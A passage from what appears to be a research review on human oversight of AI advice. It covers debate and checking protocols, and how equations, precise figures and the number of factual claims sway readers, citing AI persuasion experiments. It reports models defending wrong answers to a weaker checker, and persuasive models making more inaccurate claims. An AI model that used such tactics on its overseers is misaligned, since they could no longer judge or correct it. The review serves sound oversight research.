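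It is also unclear how many important decisions have arguments stable enough for these protocols. Barnes and Christiano believe that many do not, partly because experts often rely on intuitions from long experience that they can't turn into a short argument for a layperson. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. They accept that mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, and suggest using a proof-checking program to verify the mathematical parts of an argument. They also argue that people should distrust any argument whose conclusion depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. But a decision may be urgent even when no other kind of argument is available.

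The papers on prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity protocol contain only proofs and report no tests with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger model Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Haiku chose its own questions and did not use the random checks or the acceptance rule. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet answered normally, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers without change and only 25% of its right ones. A checker's approval may therefore be weak evidence that an answer is right when the questions exceed the checker's knowledge.

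Zhang and colleagues propose a study that would compare three kinds of human review: a single review of the whole claim, small checks with all the evidence supplied in advance, and small checks with evidence on request. Everyone would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. The researchers would record which false claims reviewers accepted, which true ones they rejected, and whether each failure came from an inadequate answer or the reviewer's own mistake.

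## Equations, statistics and the number of claims as means of persuasion

The theorems about debate take a person's judgement of a claim as given, but the way an AI system presents a claim can change that judgement. A recall recommendation might seem more credible than it should because it includes an equation, a precise figure such as 74.6%, or many facts. A full probability model usually contains all of these, along with a calculation that the reader can rerun. Researchers have mostly studied these elements separately and found that their effects differ.

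### Equations that mean nothing

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that researchers there were too in awe of equations. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job prospects. Eriksson added an equation to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

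The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the other one:

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is statistically clear but modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. It did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson also counts medicine among the fields without an effect, but with only 16 people in that group, the true average could plausibly be anything from a 5-point disadvantage to an 11-point advantage. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical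 training itself explained the difference between fields.

The equation played no part in either abstract's argument and its symbols were unexplained, so readers couldn't follow a calculation or change an input. In the recall model, by contrast, every figure refers to a failure rate or a test report. The experiment gives reason to worry about overseers who are impressed by mathematics they don't understand, but it didn't test mathematics that readers can use.

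Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported a larger effect from graphs and formulas in 2014. *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (Preston, 2014) describes an experiment in which 61 people read that an invented drug cut the chance of catching a cold from 87% to 47%. About 68% of those who read only the text believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 97% of those who also saw a bar chart of the same numbers. With about 30 people in each group, the gap is eight or nine people. In another experiment, people expected a drug to work for almost six hours if they saw its chemical formula and for a little under four if they didn't. In the description Preston quotes, the H in the formula stands for helium instead of hydrogen, so a reader who understood the formula had a reason to trust the description less.

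The result for charts has not replicated well. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications with 623 people in total and found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only very slightly. FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, lists no other replication attempts.

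Journals have retracted several of Wansink's other papers. In Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, Tal replied that he had run this study himself and that another researcher had reanalysed one of its datasets and got the same result. But reanalysing the same data can't rule out a chance result in a small sample, so the replications deserve more weight. They concerned charts, so only the original experiment supports the finding about the chemical formula.

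### Precise figures

People may take a more precise figure as a sign that the speaker knows more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues. In one, people thought somebody who answered a geography question with "20.85 miles" was more confident than somebody who answered "21 miles". In the other, people playing a price-guessing game preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested figures like $60.

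Zhang and Schwarz (2013) note that precision stops influencing people once they doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, forecasters may seem more expert if they give a number than if they say "unlikely", unless the precision seems unwarranted.

An AI system can add digits to an estimate however little it knows. In the recall model, lowering the base probability from 10% to 9% changes the answer from 75% to 73%, and the company could hardly tell from its records which base probability is right. A decimal place in the answer would therefore be meaningless. An overseer can work this out from the inputs, but not from a final figure such as "74.6%" alone.

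Intelligence officials have long worried that numbers make guesswork look rigorous. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry in experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour.

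However, numbers made people more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially if their estimates were poor. A safety manager who writes down a probability before opening the system's model, to avoid relying too much on the model, may therefore start out too sure of that probability. Friedman and colleagues think that training might correct this.

Numbers can also distort a decision when only some of the considerations are quantified. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this effect, with more than 23,000 people. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a higher-rated hotel and a cheaper one. The higher-rated hotel was chosen by 51.6% of people when ratings were shown as numbers and prices as rows of cash symbols, but by only 33.0% when prices were shown as numbers and ratings as rows of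 stars.

People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to this bias, and measured mathematical skill made no clear difference. So the training that seemed to protect some of Eriksson's readers might not protect an overseer. If an AI system gives a number for the chance of failure but describes the harm of a needless recall only in words, the manager may give that harm too little weight. The company can reduce this risk by accounting for both kinds of harm when it sets the recall threshold in advance.

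Figures can also draw attention to the wrong task. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports studies with 3,193 people, which found that people are tempted to calculate when a problem contains numbers, even if the right answer needs no calculation. Increasing the numerical demands of a problem led to fewer correct answers. A manager could similarly spend the available time confirming that 1/9 × 27 is 3 and never ask to see the test reports.

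### More claims, less accuracy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the number of factual claims affects how persuasive a model is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation, not that 10% of people changed sides.

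The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also produced the most claims. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

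A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when the researchers told them to supply facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to supply facts | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
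| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The researchers also estimated the effects of the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training. Conversations in those conditions averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. People received about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. They also received more accurate claims, 15.5 instead of 4.7, so they may have learned more true things as well as more false ones.

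The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion and not its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Accuracy can still suffer when nobody rewards falsehood. In another test, the system sent whichever of at least twelve possible replies a second model predicted would persuade best. With openly available models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A developer who rewards an AI adviser whenever people accept its advice might get a similar result, just as training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

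### AI systems against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall advantage for either AI or human persuaders. Most of those studies used models that are now several generations old.

Newer models have a clear advantage in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals and were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.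 The AI systems moved people by about 12.9 points on average:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

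The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made around 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It then only tied with debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying their earlier conversations.

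Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly. The number of claims could therefore explain much of the AI's advantage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the limit also changed the length and speed of the messages, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The limit also lowered people's ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was less than their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned.

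Each extra claim seems to add less as the number of claims grows. The AI lost 4.2 points when about 25 claims were removed, or 0.17 points per claim, which is roughly half the figure from the 2025 experiments.

### Do people weigh the claims or count them?

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without examining the claims.

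Suppose an AI system cites ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Their combined ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so they should be about as convincing as a single report with a ratio of 2.6. A manager overseeing the system who counts the pieces of evidence instead of weighing them would find them far more convincing than that, and would also be impressed by ten claims about the same test.

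The experiments can't separate these explanations because conversations with more claims also tended to contain more evidence and more chances to hit on the right argument. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied. These results show that people had trouble recognising false claims. They don't show that people were persuaded by the number of claims, because somebody who carefully weighed a false claim and believed it would be persuaded too.

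Researchers could test this by varying the number of claims and the strength of the evidence separately. One version of a message might report a laboratory test in a single sentence, while another might add the test's date, temperature, equipment and staff as separate claims that don't strengthen the case. If the second version persuaded more people, they would be responding to the number of claims. If a stronger test result persuaded more people when the number of claims stayed the same, they would be weighing the evidence at least to some extent, though they could be responding to the number of claims as well.

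An explicit probability model might help with this problem, because all the details of one test have to share a single likelihood ratio. But the model also adds claims. The recall model contains ten before anyone explains them: one base probability, the existence of three reports, and two probabilities for each report. A reader who counts claims could be persuaded by the number alone.

AI advice may tend to use statistics even when nobody asks the system to persuade. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Essays by people who used the model heavily contained more statistical arguments and appeals to expert opinion than essays by people without it, who drew more on personal experience. The participants decided how much to use the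 model, and another language model classified the arguments, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may favour whatever most people find convincing, but they did not test this.

### A debt statistic and its spreadsheet

A case from economics shows how long an influential statistic can go uncorrected when readers don't have the calculation behind it. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, compared economic growth at different levels of public debt in 20 rich countries since 1946. It reported average growth of −0.1% when debt exceeded 90% of a country's annual output, far below the average at any lower level of debt. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the research when arguing for cuts in public spending.

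The figure was influential for about three years. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce it from public data and asked for the original spreadsheet, which Reinhart and Rogoff sent. One of its formulas left out five countries because it averaged too few rows. In 2013, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected average of 2.2%.

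As with the drug companies' models, the debatable choices mattered more than the spreadsheet error. The faulty formula alone accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two figures. The rest came mainly from the omission of some postwar years and from a disputed way of averaging, which gave every country the same weight however many years it had spent above the 90% line. New Zealand's single year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but defended their other choices. The corrected figures still show slower growth at high debt, but without the sudden drop.

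Nobody knows how much of the figure's influence came from its precision and how much from the reputation of two Harvard economists, or whether governments would have cut spending anyway. Readers couldn't rerun the calculation from the published average alone, but the spreadsheet let one student find the faulty formula and show how much each choice affected the result. This happened only because somebody asked for the spreadsheet and spent time checking it, which the people who cited the figure apparently had not done.

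### From persuasion to finding errors

The AI persuasion experiments measured changes in political attitudes, which usually cannot be scored as right or wrong. A safety manager, however, has to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones. An explicit model might help with that without changing average agreement with the recommendations, so an experiment that measured only persuasion could miss the benefit.

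Being persuaded by true evidence is also not a mistake. A manager who moves from 10% to 75% after reading three genuine, independent reports has done what Bayes' rule requires. Shifts this large are worrying when people would have moved just as far for false claims, and the 2026 experiments give some evidence of that. However, the participants could rely only on the conversation, while the manager can ask the laboratory for its reports.

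Expertise may slightly reduce AI's persuasive advantage over humans. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, that advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. However, the participants were members of the public who rated their own knowledge or answered questions about politics, not professionals judging advice in their own field.

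The form of the advice also affects how persuasive it is. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that it had written. A manager who reads a written recall model may therefore be easier to protect from undue persuasion than one who discusses it with the system, but the reader cannot ask questions. Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to protect the manager, who has to decide on the recall soon after reading the advice.

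No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI advice with and without an explicit probability model and measured how well they told sound advice from faulty advice. The apartment experiments came close. Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, but that formula had no base probability or likelihood ratios to question. Friedman and colleagues compared numerical probabilities with verbal ones but didn't show a calculation for either.
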